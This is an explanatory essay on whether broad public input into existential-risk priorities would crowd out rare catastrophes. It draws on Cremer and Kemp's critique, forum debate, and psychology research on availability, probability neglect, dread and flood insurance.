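# Whether broad public input would crowd out low-probability catastrophic risks

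## What is the worry about public input?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The usual candidates are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change, asteroid strikes and advanced artificial intelligence. Scholars began to study these risks as a group only in the early 2000s, after the philosopher Nick Bostrom offered the first formal definitions, and the field is still small. Private donors fund much of it. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) reports that by December 2021 one foundation, Open Philanthropy, had given $99 million to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness and $196 million to work on potential risks from AI, though not all of the AI money went to existential risk.

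Many of these dangers are tail risks, meaning low-probability risks of catastrophic harm. A fairly small circle of researchers and donors decides which dangers get attention, research and money. This agenda-setting comes before anyone decides how to solve a problem. Some scholars want the public to take part in it. Others fear that the public would favour harms it can see and crowd out rare catastrophes, which would then lose attention or money.

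Public input is any procedure through which people who are neither specialists nor funders influence priorities. An opinion poll is the weakest form, since officials and foundations can ignore it. A citizens' assembly demands more of participants. Residents chosen by lottery hear from experts, debate, and vote on recommendations that a government can usually reject. Participatory budgeting gives residents a sum of money to allocate. Referendums and ballot measures can bind a government. Elections are also binding, but voters have to express their opinions on every issue through a single vote.

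The scope of the public's decision matters as much as how binding it is. An assembly that controlled a foundation's whole budget could move every dollar from pandemics to schools. If it controlled only a fund that the foundation had already reserved for catastrophes, it could only move money from one catastrophe to another.

### The case for wider participation

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp wrote their paper as researchers in the field, she at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and he at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In a version later published as a book chapter, they begin by criticizing the definition of existential risk. Bostrom counts as existential any risk that would permanently destroy humanity's potential for "desirable" development, and he ties that potential to technological maturity. Cremer and Kemp (2024) point out in *Democratising Risk* that, by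 this definition, a humanity that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology would have suffered an existential catastrophe, in the same class as extinction by nuclear war. They doubt that many people would agree.

Cremer and Kemp trace the definition to what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines three philosophical positions. Transhumanists see value in humans becoming something beyond human. Total utilitarians aim for the greatest sum of well-being, regardless of who has it or when they live. Strong longtermists believe that effects on the far future should, at least in some situations, decide what people do now. Cremer and Kemp argue that each position is rare and the combination rarer. In one survey, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism. A 2007 survey of 760 members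 of the World Transhumanist Association found that 90 per cent were men and the median age was in the early thirties. They admit that the evidence on the wider public is thin, and nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist premises.

Cremer and Kemp also argue that the field's researchers and funders are unrepresentative. Most researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, analytic moral philosophers dominate the highest levels, and very rich donors supply a disproportionate share of the funds and often sit on advisory boards. They concede that an unrepresentative view may be correct, but they object to a whole field relying on one contested view while its scholars advise governments and the United Nations.

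Their remedies are milder than the title suggests and don't include a popular vote on the research budget. They would separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of extinction and of the ideal future, borrow methods from disaster research and climate science, and recruit scholars with different values and training. Policy recommendations would then go through deliberative assemblies and need approval from a wider pool of citizens.

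Cremer came closer to that in *EA Structural Reforms*, a list she drew up for funders. "EA" stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and finances much of the work on existential risk. She proposed that the movement make its funding decisions collectively within five years. It would start with small pots of money in a safe cause area and test different procedures. In each, people would exchange arguments publicly and then vote, with due weight given to subject experts. Random samples of effective altruists would also review the decisions of one existing grant committee. Most voters would belong to the movement, although the list leaves room for people "beyond" it in some decisions. A lottery among effective altruists would spread power more widely, but it would reveal little about what the general public wants.

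Cremer and Kemp favor wider participation partly because it would add legitimacy. Everyone bears the risk of extinction, so scholars who claim to protect humanity need strong reasons for leaving most of it out. They also expect participation to restrain extreme decisions. A strict techno-utopian calculation could justify sacrificing a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of a glorious far future, but they argue that ordinary citizens would be unlikely to agree to this.

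Their most ambitious argument is that participation would make the study of risk more accurate. They rely on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed with a mathematical model and simulations that a diverse group of problem-solvers can beat a more uniform group whose members are individually better. The political theorist Hélène Landemore extended the idea to democracy, which she expects to produce better choices on average than rule by a wise few.

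How far this applies to tail risks depends on the kind of mistakes people make. Suppose each person's estimate of a danger equals the true figure plus two errors, one that varies independently from person to person and one that everyone shares. Averaging the estimates of *n* people divides the variance of the independent error by *n*, so it almost vanishes in a crowd of a thousand, but the shared error stays the same size. If nearly everyone underrates disasters that have never happened, asking more people will not help. One critic of the paper, who had written a doctoral thesis on democratic theory, made this point and gave independent central banks as a case where a less democratic procedure seems to do better. But the argument also applies to specialists, because a few hundred researchers with similar training and the same donors can share an error too, and they have fewer outsiders around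 to notice it.

Cremer and Kemp deny that cognitive biases leave the public unconcerned about global catastrophes. They cite surveys that found little support for using nuclear weapons and strong support for action on climate change, and they note that citizens' assemblies on climate have recommended sweeping measures. They add that when experts complain about public attitudes to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, it is usually because they think people are too cautious. This is decent evidence that the public isn't complacent, but weaker evidence about how it would set an agenda, because these hazards have had decades of publicity and we can't infer from support for action on one danger how people would divide a budget among several.

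### The neglected-causes objection

David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risk, raised the central objection in a debate about the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argued that consensus and other democratic methods may suit governance, but that using them to allocate funds is incompatible with finding neglected causes. He thought they would also rule out "hits-based" giving, in which a donor backs many long shots and expects a few successes to make up for the failures. Although he disagreed with Cremer and Kemp about funding, he spent much of the exchange defending the paper against readers who took democracy to mean that everybody votes on everything. He pointed to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as a body that works by consensus and still relies on experts.

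Effective altruists look for large problems that few others are working on, because an extra dollar tends to achieve more there. A donor who follows a majority vote will pass over a cause that almost nobody has heard of, however good the case for it. The money will go instead to a cause that already has many supporters, and so probably has funding from others.

The argument is strong against polls and quick votes. It is weaker against procedures in which people learn before they choose, since an assembly might take up an obscure danger after a week of evidence that its members would never have named at the start. Neglect also does not prove that a cause is important, since some causes deserve the little support they get. A donor who has to persuade a hundred strangers may discover that a cause is weak sooner than one who decides alone.

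The critic with the doctorate went further. He thought that if a global citizens' assembly with no preset aim divided all the money that now goes to protecting the long-term future, work on nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI safety would very probably lose much of its funding. Another participant replied that the critic had offered little beyond intuition, and that judging an assembly by how closely it copied existing grants would assume those grants were right. Both replies were fair, but neither side had tested the prediction.

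A separate complaint concerns ownership. *The EA community does not own its donors’ money*, an essay on the same forum, traces the push for democratic control of funds to Cremer's list and calls such control "at best confused and at worst highly destructive". This complaint is about who is entitled to decide, so it would apply even if the public judged tail risks perfectly.

### Expected loss

The case for spending on tail risks usually rests on expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Take an invented example. One hazard has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing a billion people. Another kills 100,000 people every year without fail. The expected loss from the rare hazard is

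1/1,000 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000,000 deaths a year,

which is ten times the toll of the certain one. Yet in 999 years out of 1,000 the rare hazard kills nobody. An official who watched both for a fifty-year career would have about a 95 per cent chance of never seeing the rare disaster, and would meanwhile count five million deaths from the other. Experience would teach that official the wrong lesson, and the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener has a name, the tragedy of the "uncommons", for the neglect that can follow.

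The comparison in the example depends heavily on a probability that nobody can observe. At a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 the two hazards are equally bad, and at 1 in 100,000 the certain harm is ten times worse. Years without a catastrophe are little help in choosing between these figures, because it would take about 3,000 of them in a row to reject the 1-in-1,000 figure at the usual 5 per cent level. For this reason Cremer and Kemp distrust expected-value arguments about existential risk, where probabilities are low and very uncertain and a precise figure can make a guess look like a measurement. They also worry about what happens when the stakes grow without limit. Bostrom counts the enormous number of people who might live in the future and concludes that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives. By the same logic, a large enough imagined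 disaster would deserve attention however far-fetched it was. Cremer and Kemp suggest a plausibility threshold to screen out such cases.

Even when people agree on the probabilities, the next dollar is not always best spent on the problem with the larger expected loss. Suppose a given sum would halve the certain harm, saving 50,000 lives a year, but would cut the chance of the rare disaster by one per cent of its current level, saving 10,000 a year in expectation. Spending the money on the certain harm would save more lives, so a voter who chooses it may have understood the problem perfectly well.

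### Three claims inside the worry

The fear that public input would crowd out tail risks combines three claims, and evidence can bear on each of them separately:

- The public gives tail risks less weight than it should.
- The agenda is a fixed pie, so whatever one risk gains another must lose.
- Public input would actually move the agenda.

Whether the public would give catastrophic risks less weight than it should depends partly on why it gives them little weight. People may misjudge how likely a disaster is, an error that information could correct. Or they may judge the likelihood accurately and still care more about people alive today than about future generations, which is a disagreement about values on which specialists have no special authority. The relevant comparison is also with current donors, researchers and legislators, not with a perfectly rational planner. If they already neglect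 a catastrophic risk, public input could hardly reduce the attention it gets and might increase it.

Whether more support for one risk means less for another depends on whose resources are involved. A foundation with a set annual budget can give more to one programme only by giving less to another. Public attention and government spending are more flexible. Alarm about a familiar harm might draw new money into a whole area, including its rarer dangers, or it might use up the time that a legislature had for the subject, and the definition of expected loss does not determine which will happen.

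People can hold strong opinions without influencing decisions. Most respondents to a poll may say they fear a danger but then vote on the price of food. Officials can ignore an assembly's recommendations. When a vote is binding, the counting rule affects how much weight a minority's concern about a rare disaster receives. The public could therefore neglect tail risks, or care deeply about them, without changing the agenda.

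Experts disagree about whether an AI catastrophe is a low-probability risk. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the coming century at one in six, with AI as the largest contributor, and some scholars hold that the danger from AI is clearly too probable to count as remote. Cremer and Kemp call such estimates doubtful, and other experts regard the whole scenario as speculation. This disagreement affects what polls can show, because if someone fears AI because she expects it to go badly, her answer is little evidence of how she would treat a danger she considered rare.

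## Why might people overlook disasters they have never seen?

Psychology provides much of the support for the fear that the public would neglect tail risks. People often judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit that Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, called the availability heuristic. It suggests that a disaster nobody remembers will seem less likely than it is. But the same habit can make people exaggerate a danger, so their judgment depends heavily on which hazards they can call to mind and how they learned about them.

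### Judging by what comes to mind

Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first letter of an English word or as the third. All five are more common in third place, but 105 of the 152 chose first place for most of the letters, and the typical guess was that first place was twice as common. It is easier to think of words that begin with K than of words with K as the third letter, like "make". In another version of the experiment, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

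In a second experiment, people listened to a recording of 39 names. Some heard 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and others heard the reverse. Those who tried to write the names down remembered an average of 12.3 of the famous ones and 8.4 of the others. A separate group of 99 were asked whether the list held more men or more women, and 80 wrongly picked the sex with the famous names.

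Tversky and Kahneman thought ease of recall was a useful clue to frequency, because common things are usually easier to recall. It misleads people when something else, such as fame, makes examples easy or hard to remember.

Anyone could check the answers to these puzzles by counting, but at the end of the paper Tversky and Kahneman speculated about events so unusual that past cases seem irrelevant. They suggested that people imagine a story leading from the present to the event, and judge the event's likelihood by how plausible the story is or how hard it was to invent. If no story comes to mind, the event seems impossible. They quoted the geographer Robert Kates, who had studied people living with floods and called them "prisoners of their experience". The floods these people had recently been through seemed to set an upper limit on the losses they thought worth worrying about.

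A story can also make a disaster come to mind too easily. Tversky and Kahneman thought that many readers would have felt that an accidental nuclear war was more likely after watching a film about one. Nobody has lived through such a war, so people can picture a disaster that has never happened.

### The tragedy of the uncommons

Wiener (2016), in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, used these ideas to explain why societies neglect rare catastrophes. The title plays on the "tragedy of the commons", in which people ruin a shared pasture or fishery because each gains by taking more. Societies often learn to manage a commons, partly because they can see it running down. In a 2005 review of two books on catastrophe, Wiener had pointed out that an asteroid strike or an engineered plague might come suddenly, without such a warning, and leave no time to respond.

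In *Risk and Regulatory Policy*, a talk at an OECD conference, Wiener (2010) gives psychological and political reasons why people overlook disasters they have never seen. A catastrophe that has never happened provides no memory to alarm people, which he calls the "unavailability heuristic". He adds "mass numbing", the psychologist Paul Slovic's term for the way concern can fail to keep pace with the number of victims. The first political reason he gives is short-termism, because preventing a rare disaster brings leaders few rewards while they are in office. The second is weak deterrence, because a bank that expects a government rescue has less reason to avoid a collapse, and nobody can punish an institution that the catastrophe has wiped out.

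The political causes affect officials and companies at least as much as ordinary citizens, so keeping the public out of agenda-setting would not remove these causes. A foundation with its own money, though, might escape some of the pressure for quick results.

Wiener also thinks that experts worry more than the public about the very rarest catastrophes, which reverses the usual pattern. Usually, the public worries more than experts about unusual hazards recently in the news, such as a terrorist attack, while experts worry more about familiar ones. If he is right, giving the public more influence would tend to move attention away from the rarest catastrophes.

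In a 2010 talk, Wiener illustrated the reversal with a schematic graph of concern against probability, which shows a hypothesis rather than measured data. He also said that public concern was rising, especially about longer-term and less likely risks, and attributed this to wealth, better science and news coverage. Both claims can be true if concern rises for dangers that get publicity and stays low for the rest. But then a risk could leave Wiener's category without ever happening, because people had heard a great deal about it.

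He also doesn't assume that more worry is always better. The number of conceivable catastrophes grows as people consider less likely ones, and no society can prepare for all of them. Trying to prevent one could also cause another.

### Why people overestimate some rare dangers

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) found in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* that people overestimated rare causes of death, which suggests that people don't simply ignore rare events. They asked students in Oregon how many Americans died each year from each cause on a list. As a starting point, they told one group that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year and the other that electrocution killed 1,000.

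Botulism, a rare form of food poisoning, killed about two people a year. The average guess was 379 in the first group and 88 in the second. These averages are geometric means, which limit the effect of a few extreme guesses. Heart disease killed about 738,000 people a year, and the average guesses were 25,900 and 21,503. The first group overestimated deaths from causes that killed fewer than about 800 people a year and underestimated deaths from more common causes.

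Part of this may come from how people estimate numbers rather than from fear. People who are unsure of a number may start from a middling figure and adjust it too little, so they overestimate small numbers and underestimate large ones. Lichtenstein and colleagues considered this explanation, and the group with the higher starting figure gave higher guesses for most causes. The students also got the rough order right. The first group thought heart disease killed about 68 times as many people as botulism, when the true ratio was about 369,000. Someone who divided a health budget according to those guesses would still give heart disease far more, but would spend far too much on botulism.

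Among causes with similar death tolls, the students also tended to overestimate dramatic ones, such as tornadoes, and to underestimate less dramatic ones, such as diabetes. Both groups thought floods killed more people than asthma, which killed nine times as many. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that news coverage contributed to these errors. In 184 issues of the local paper, homicide deaths appeared 9.6 times as often as suicides, although suicide was more common. The errors were also hard to correct, since warning new groups of students about publicity and memorable examples did not improve their answers.

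Pachur (2024) cast doubt on this link with the news in *The perception of dramatic risks*, which reanalyzed the original data together with later studies from Germany and Switzerland. The media overreported dramatic deaths in all three countries, but people reliably overestimated those deaths only in the original study. Pachur concluded that people seem to rely more on deaths among people they know than on what they read. His method compared rankings, so it could have missed finer distortions, and it contrasted dramatic causes with quiet ones rather than testing the general tendency to overestimate rare causes. Even so, if people do judge danger mainly from their own social circle, they are especially likely to overlook a disaster that has never happened, because nobody knows a victim.

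People may overestimate deaths from botulism yet overlook a global catastrophe because botulism is more familiar. Lichtenstein and colleagues chose causes of death with yearly statistics and left out obscure ones. They also named each hazard when they asked for a number, so nobody could forget that it existed. Smallpox had killed nobody in the United States since 1949, but the two groups still guessed 88 and 37 deaths a year, apparently because the disease was familiar.

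Whether people overestimate or overlook a rare hazard thus seems to depend on whether cases or vivid stories come readily to mind. When they do, people can overestimate the hazard many times over. If it is also frightening, they may fall into probability neglect, reacting to how bad the outcome would be while largely ignoring how likely it is. They may never think of a hazard that nobody has mentioned. Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people overestimated rare, dramatic dangers and underestimated likely ones, and suspected that these errors might be even greater for activities that lacked good statistics, such as genetic engineering research and nuclear waste disposal.

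Campaigners can change how easily a danger comes to mind. Kuran and Sunstein (1999) describe "availability cascades", in which people adopt a belief about a risk partly because others seem to hold it and partly to keep those people's approval. Activists can start a cascade deliberately, and the effects may be useful or harmful. A campaign could therefore end the public's neglect of a particular tail risk.

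### Learning from experience or from a description

How people learn about a rare event also affects how much weight they give it. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students at the Technion in Haifa choices between pairs of gambles. Half read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The others saw two unlabeled buttons on a screen and learned what each paid by pressing it. They could press the buttons as many times as they liked before making one choice for real money, at two cents a point.

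There were six problems, and each student faced three of them. The table gives the percentage who chose the option containing the rare outcome.

| Option with the rare outcome | Alternative | Rare outcome | Read a description | Learned by sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for sure | Winning nothing | 36 | 88 |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 4 | 64 | 44 |
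| 10% chance of losing 32 | Lose 3 for sure | Losing 32 | 36 | 72 |
| 80% chance of losing 4 | Lose 3 for sure | Losing nothing | 72 | 44 |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for sure | Winning 32 | 48 | 20 |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 32 | 64 | 12 |

The third problem most closely resembles a disaster. Students chose between a small certain loss, like an insurance premium, and a 10 per cent chance of a loss more than ten times as large. Of those who read the odds, 36 per cent took the risk, compared with 72 per cent of those who had sampled the buttons. Across all six problems, the two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average, always in the direction expected if experience led people to give rare outcomes less weight. The difference was statistically significant in every problem except the second.

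The students who sampled stopped early, after a median of 15 presses across both buttons. Small samples tend to miss rare events. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble in which one outcome has a 10 per cent chance on each draw, they should see that outcome twice on average, but about 392 of them will see it once or never, and only 323 will see it more than twice. In the experiment, 78 per cent of students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. When the rare outcome was bad, students who had seen it less often than expected chose the risky option 92 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for those who had seen it at least as often as expected.

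Researchers disagree about whether small samples explain the whole effect. Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that students had mostly seen too few rare outcomes, as Barron and Ursino (2013) recount in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*. Barron and Ursino argue that people underweight rare events by more than this sampling error explains. Both sides would expect experience to give people little reason to worry about a disaster that has never happened. They differ more about the remedy, because giving people accurate odds should correct the problem if unlucky samples are the only cause, but may not be enough if people also discount rare events they have seen.

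Someone answering a public consultation from memory is like the students with the buttons. A member of a citizens' assembly who has just heard an expert explain the odds is closer to the students who read them, and might give a rare catastrophe more weight, perhaps even too much. This is only an analogy, though. Hertwig and colleagues counted any probability of 20 per cent or less as rare, and the worst loss was 64 cents.

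Even a lifetime is a small sample for real disasters. If a disaster has probability *p* each year, and the years are independent, the chance of going *n* years without seeing it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This formula gives the official's 95 per cent chance of never seeing a 1-in-1,000 disaster in a fifty-year career. Even a 1-in-100 disaster would go unseen for that long with probability 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61. It takes about 69 years to have an even chance of seeing the 1-in-100 disaster, and about 693 years for the 1-in-1,000 one. People can also learn from disasters elsewhere. If 1,000 towns each face a 1-in-100 flood, about ten will flood in an average year, and the others can learn from them. People can't learn about global catastrophes this way, because there is only one world to observe.

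Human extinction is harder still to learn from. Nobody would survive to record it, so people looking back will always find that it has never happened, whether the yearly risk was one in a thousand or one in a billion. Wiener argues for acting in advance because people cannot learn from experience in this case, not because of uncertainty itself. Scientists can get indirect evidence about some hazards, for example by studying past asteroid collisions, but they have no comparable record for a wholly new technology.

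### Insurance against rare losses

Flood insurance shows how people respond to a rare danger outside the laboratory. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2013) compared records of large regional floods with insurance policies across the United States. The number of policies jumped in the year after a flood, then fell steadily back to its earlier level. Communities that had stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one also bought more insurance, though the increase was about a third as large. News coverage may explain this, although people could also have heard about the flood from neighbors and relatives.

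Buying insurance after a flood can be reasonable, since the flood may reveal something about the risk, but forgetting earlier floods is harder to justify. Gallagher found that the pattern of insurance purchases best fitted people who update their beliefs sensibly but forget past floods or know too little about them. In a 2014 summary of the work, he noted that homeowners gave little weight to floods from many years earlier, even though official maps summarize the risk. The maps apparently influenced them less than a recent flood did.

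*The Effect of Flood Exposure on Insurance Adoption Among US Households* (Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke, 2024) cites estimates that more than two-thirds of American properties exposed to flooding have no flood insurance. In laboratory studies reported in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977), people bought more insurance against small, fairly likely losses than against large, unlikely ones. One explanation was that people refuse to protect themselves against losses whose probability falls below some threshold.

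Kunreuther and Pauly (2004) argue in *Neglecting Disaster* that finding out the true probability of a rare event takes time and effort, and that a person may reasonably decide it isn't worth the trouble. If so, public deliberation has an advantage over private choice, because one group of experts can do the work once and explain the result to everyone. How they present it might also matter. A 1-in-100 yearly risk sounds small, but it amounts to a 39 per cent chance over fifty years. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* examines whether showing people such cumulative figures leads them to protect themselves more.

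Some people ignore unlikely losses, but others pay too much to insure against them. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) had people bid real money to insure against losing $4, at probabilities from 1 to 90 per cent. Average bids were close to the expected loss except at 1 per cent, where the expected loss was four cents. There, some people bid nothing and others bid far more than the insurance was worth. The same split appeared when the researchers raised the loss to $40, making the expected loss 40 cents, and it lasted through 50 rounds.

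The two groups did not converge with experience, and the average described neither group well. If public opinion on tail risks is split in the same way, a majority might vote to ignore a danger that a minority would pay heavily to prevent, while averaging everyone's preferred budget might give it substantial funding.

People may be less likely to ignore an unlikely loss when its odds are uncertain. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports that, in an experiment with larger sums, many people would pay nothing for insurance against very unlikely losses, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the probabilities were vague, fewer people would pay nothing, and the others would pay more. Nobody knows the exact probability of most existential risks, so people may not dismiss them as readily as a loss with known, tiny odds.

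Most evidence on how people handle rare losses comes from private choices, which may be a poor guide to how they would set public priorities. A homeowner who skips flood insurance saves the whole premium and may expect family or the government to help after a flood. A voter who supports a flood barrier pays only a small part of its cost and can't have it unless other people pay too. The same person could sensibly refuse the insurance and vote for the barrier, so studies of how voters respond to disaster spending are more relevant. Insurance choices can't show how much people want their government to prevent extinction, because nobody would be left to collect a payout.

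## Why might people overreact to rare disasters instead?

People can also worry too much about a disaster that will almost certainly never happen. Cass Sunstein called one cause of this probability neglect. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he argued that people pay less attention to the odds of a harm when they feel strongly about it. If the public treats catastrophes this way, its input would give a frightening tail risk more weight than the odds justify, rather than crowd it out.

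A vivid image can trigger both probability neglect and the availability heuristic, so the two are easily confused. Someone who relies on the heuristic overestimates the chance of a plane crash because she can easily recall one, while someone who neglects probability may know the odds but not use them. Sunstein describes people who stop flying after a crash although they admit that the risk is tiny. Accurate figures should help people who have the odds wrong, but they do little for people who ignore the odds. In real cases it is usually hard to tell which error people are making, as Sunstein concedes, so the best evidence comes from experiments that state the odds.

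### Shocks, arsenic and side effects

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, proposed that people become less sensitive to differences in probability when an outcome stirs emotion. In the experiment that Sunstein relies on most, they asked people how much they would pay to get out of an imaginary study. For some the study carried a chance of losing $20, and for others a chance of a short, painful electric shock. When the chance rose from 1 per cent to 99 per cent, the median payment rose from $1 to $18 for avoiding the loss, but only from $7 to $10 for avoiding the shock.

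People facing the likely shock were therefore offering about 10 cents per percentage point of risk, while those facing the unlikely one were offering $7. Someone who ignored probability completely would pay the same sum at any odds, so she would overpay more per unit of risk as the danger became rarer. On this account, people should overreact most to tail risks.

Bodily reactions may follow a similar pattern. In *Risk as Feelings*, Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) reviewed evidence that emotional reactions to risk often differ from people's considered assessments. Sunstein cites studies from their review in which people waiting for a shock had a stronger physical reaction when they expected a more intense one, but the probability of getting it made no difference.

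Sunstein then tested the idea on a danger that regulators deal with, cancer from arsenic in drinking water. He asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago for the most they would pay to remove the risk. Some read only that the risk was of cancer, and others also read a gruesome description of the disease. Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, reported the same study with 67 students at Harvard Law School. The table gives the mean payment in each group, with the median in parentheses.

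| Description of the cancer | Risk removed | Chicago | Harvard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1 in 1,000,000 | $71 ($25) | $59 ($25) |
| Plain | 1 in 100,000 | $194 ($100) | $241 ($100) |
| Gruesome | 1 in 1,000,000 | $133 ($100) | $211 ($200) |
| Gruesome | 1 in 100,000 | $241 ($100) | $250 ($100) |

Harvard students who read the gruesome description offered almost the same mean payment for a risk ten times as large, and the median fell. In Chicago, a tenfold increase in risk raised the mean payment by $123 with the plain description and $108 with the gruesome one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The percentage increases, 173 and 81 per cent, make the Chicago result look stronger than it is, because most of the gap between them comes from the higher starting figure with the gruesome description.

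The groups were also very small. Those at Harvard had 13 to 20 students each, and in a group of 13, one student switching from $0 to $800, the top option, would change the mean by about $62. Law students at two elite universities don't represent the public well, and none of them had to pay the amount they chose.

Even the plain description produced far less than the roughly tenfold increase that standard theory predicts. Part of the problem may be that people have trouble telling small probabilities apart, regardless of their emotions. Sunstein cites an experiment by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues in which people offered to pay about the same average premium to insure against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10 million. If voters treat tail risks this way, they may care about all of them but be unable to tell which deserves a hundred times as much money as another.

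Attempts to repeat Rottenstreich and Hsee's work have had mixed results. Zeckhauser and Sunstein ran a revised version of the shock study and again found no significant difference between what people would pay to avoid a 1 per cent chance and a certainty. But *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018), a large replication project, could not reproduce a companion experiment from the same paper. In the original, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favorite movie star. When they had only a 1 per cent chance of getting their choice, 70 per cent preferred the kiss, compared with 35 per cent when they were certain to get it. Among the 7,218 people in the replication, the figures were 47 and 51 per cent, a small difference in the opposite direction. Because both experiments came from the same theory, this casts some doubt on the shock result, but it doesn't refute it, since hoping for a kiss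 may not work like fearing pain. FORRT's replication atlas, a public record of repeated studies, lists no other attempt.

*The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz, 2014) provides better evidence. The researchers asked 40 students how much they would pay to avoid drug side effects such as insomnia and memory loss. The students then chose between drugs with different chances of causing side effects, and between gambles in which each side effect was replaced with the sum the student had named. The two sets of choices were equivalent in money, yet students reversed their preference 46 per cent of the time. In a later experiment, the researchers tracked what people looked at before choosing. People gave less attention to probabilities when side effects were at stake.

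Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, checked how many individuals were ignoring the odds. They compared the choices of 82 students with two models. In one, people weigh each outcome by its probability, with some distortion. In the other, the minimax rule, people pick the option whose worst outcome is milder, however likely that outcome is. In one half of the sample, the weighing model best described 95 per cent of students when they chose between losses of money, and the minimax rule described nobody. When the same students chose between side effects, the minimax rule best described 31 per cent, the weighing model best described 29 per cent, and neither fitted the other 40 per cent.

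The other half of the sample helped to test a rival explanation. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010), in *Valuing Money and Things*, had argued that people find it hard to combine a probability with anything that isn't a number, even without an emotional reaction. Suter and colleagues showed these students each side effect next to the price they had put on it, but this made little difference. They also found that people were less sensitive to probability when a loss of money upset them more, which supports the emotional explanation.

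Other laboratories have done less of this work. Makani and colleagues (2024) cite six papers for the general finding that emotional outcomes lead to worse decisions, and Pachur co-wrote five of them. People may also pay more attention to probability when the pain is real. When 37 people in Atlanta chose between actual electric shocks of different strengths and probabilities, they distorted the probabilities about as much as people in other studies had with imaginary losses of money. But the lowest chance in that experiment was one in six, far higher than a tail risk. The evidence suggests that strong feelings make many people less sensitive to probability and lead some to ignore it. That is a weaker claim than Sunstein's, and none of these experiments involved a catastrophe that would affect everyone.

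### Dread and outrage

Some hazards frighten people far more than others that kill as many. To find out why, Slovic and his colleagues had people rate hazards on a range of qualities, which tended to cluster into two groups. The first, which he called dread, covers hazards that seem terrifying, uncontrollable, catastrophic or unfair in whom they harm. The second, unfamiliarity, covers hazards that are new, invisible, slow to show their effects or poorly understood by science. Dread was the better predictor of how risky people thought a hazard was. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendić et al., 2021) still describes it as a major determinant of perceived risk.

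An engineered plague would clearly score high on both. But people in these studies rated hazards that researchers had named. Dread helps explain how people react to a danger once someone raises it, and is much less useful for predicting whether they would raise it themselves.

Having someone to blame also matters. Sunstein describes experiments by Peter Sandman and colleagues that compared radiation from nuclear waste with radon, a radioactive gas that seeps naturally into basements. Even when the risks were identical, people felt more threatened by the waste and were readier to act. Their outrage had almost as much effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Comparisons with everyday risks reduced this effect, but it was still nearly as large as that of a 2,000-fold increase in risk.

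Good feelings have the opposite effect. Efendić and colleagues replicated earlier findings that people judge a technology less risky when they hear it has large benefits. Someone who likes a product may therefore think too little about its dangers.

### When each error is likelier

People tend to neglect a disaster if no story or recent news brings it to mind. They are more likely to overreact when they are thinking about it and feel strongly about it, especially if they can blame somebody. The change can be sudden because, as Sunstein notes, people tend to sort situations into "safe" and "unsafe". A danger can move from one category to the other while the odds stay the same. A search of American news from late summer 2001 found 940 references to shark attacks in one month, although there was no reliable evidence that attacks had increased.

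The table applies these conditions to four hazards. Its entries are judgments, not measurements.

| Hazard | Vivid story | Culprit | Recent coverage | Felt emotion | Likelier error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident | Chernobyl, Fukushima | Plant operator or government | Heavy after an accident | Strong dread | Overreaction |
| Engineered pandemic | Covid-19, films | Terrorist, state or laboratory | Uneven | Strong in an outbreak, then fading | Overreaction after an outbreak, neglect later |
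| Supervolcano | Only for people who have heard of it | None | Rare | Weak | Neglect |
| Runaway AI | Familiar from fiction, vague in detail | AI companies | Heavy | Fear mixed with liking for the products | Either |

The worry that public input would crowd out low-probability catastrophic risks applies most to supervolcanoes. No eruption on that scale has occurred in recorded history, nobody would be to blame for one, and most people rarely have reason to think about it. The worry applies least to nuclear accidents, though even a severe one would fall far short of an existential catastrophe. AI is the hardest case to judge, partly because public alarm is an overreaction only if the danger is remote, and experts disagree widely about the probability.

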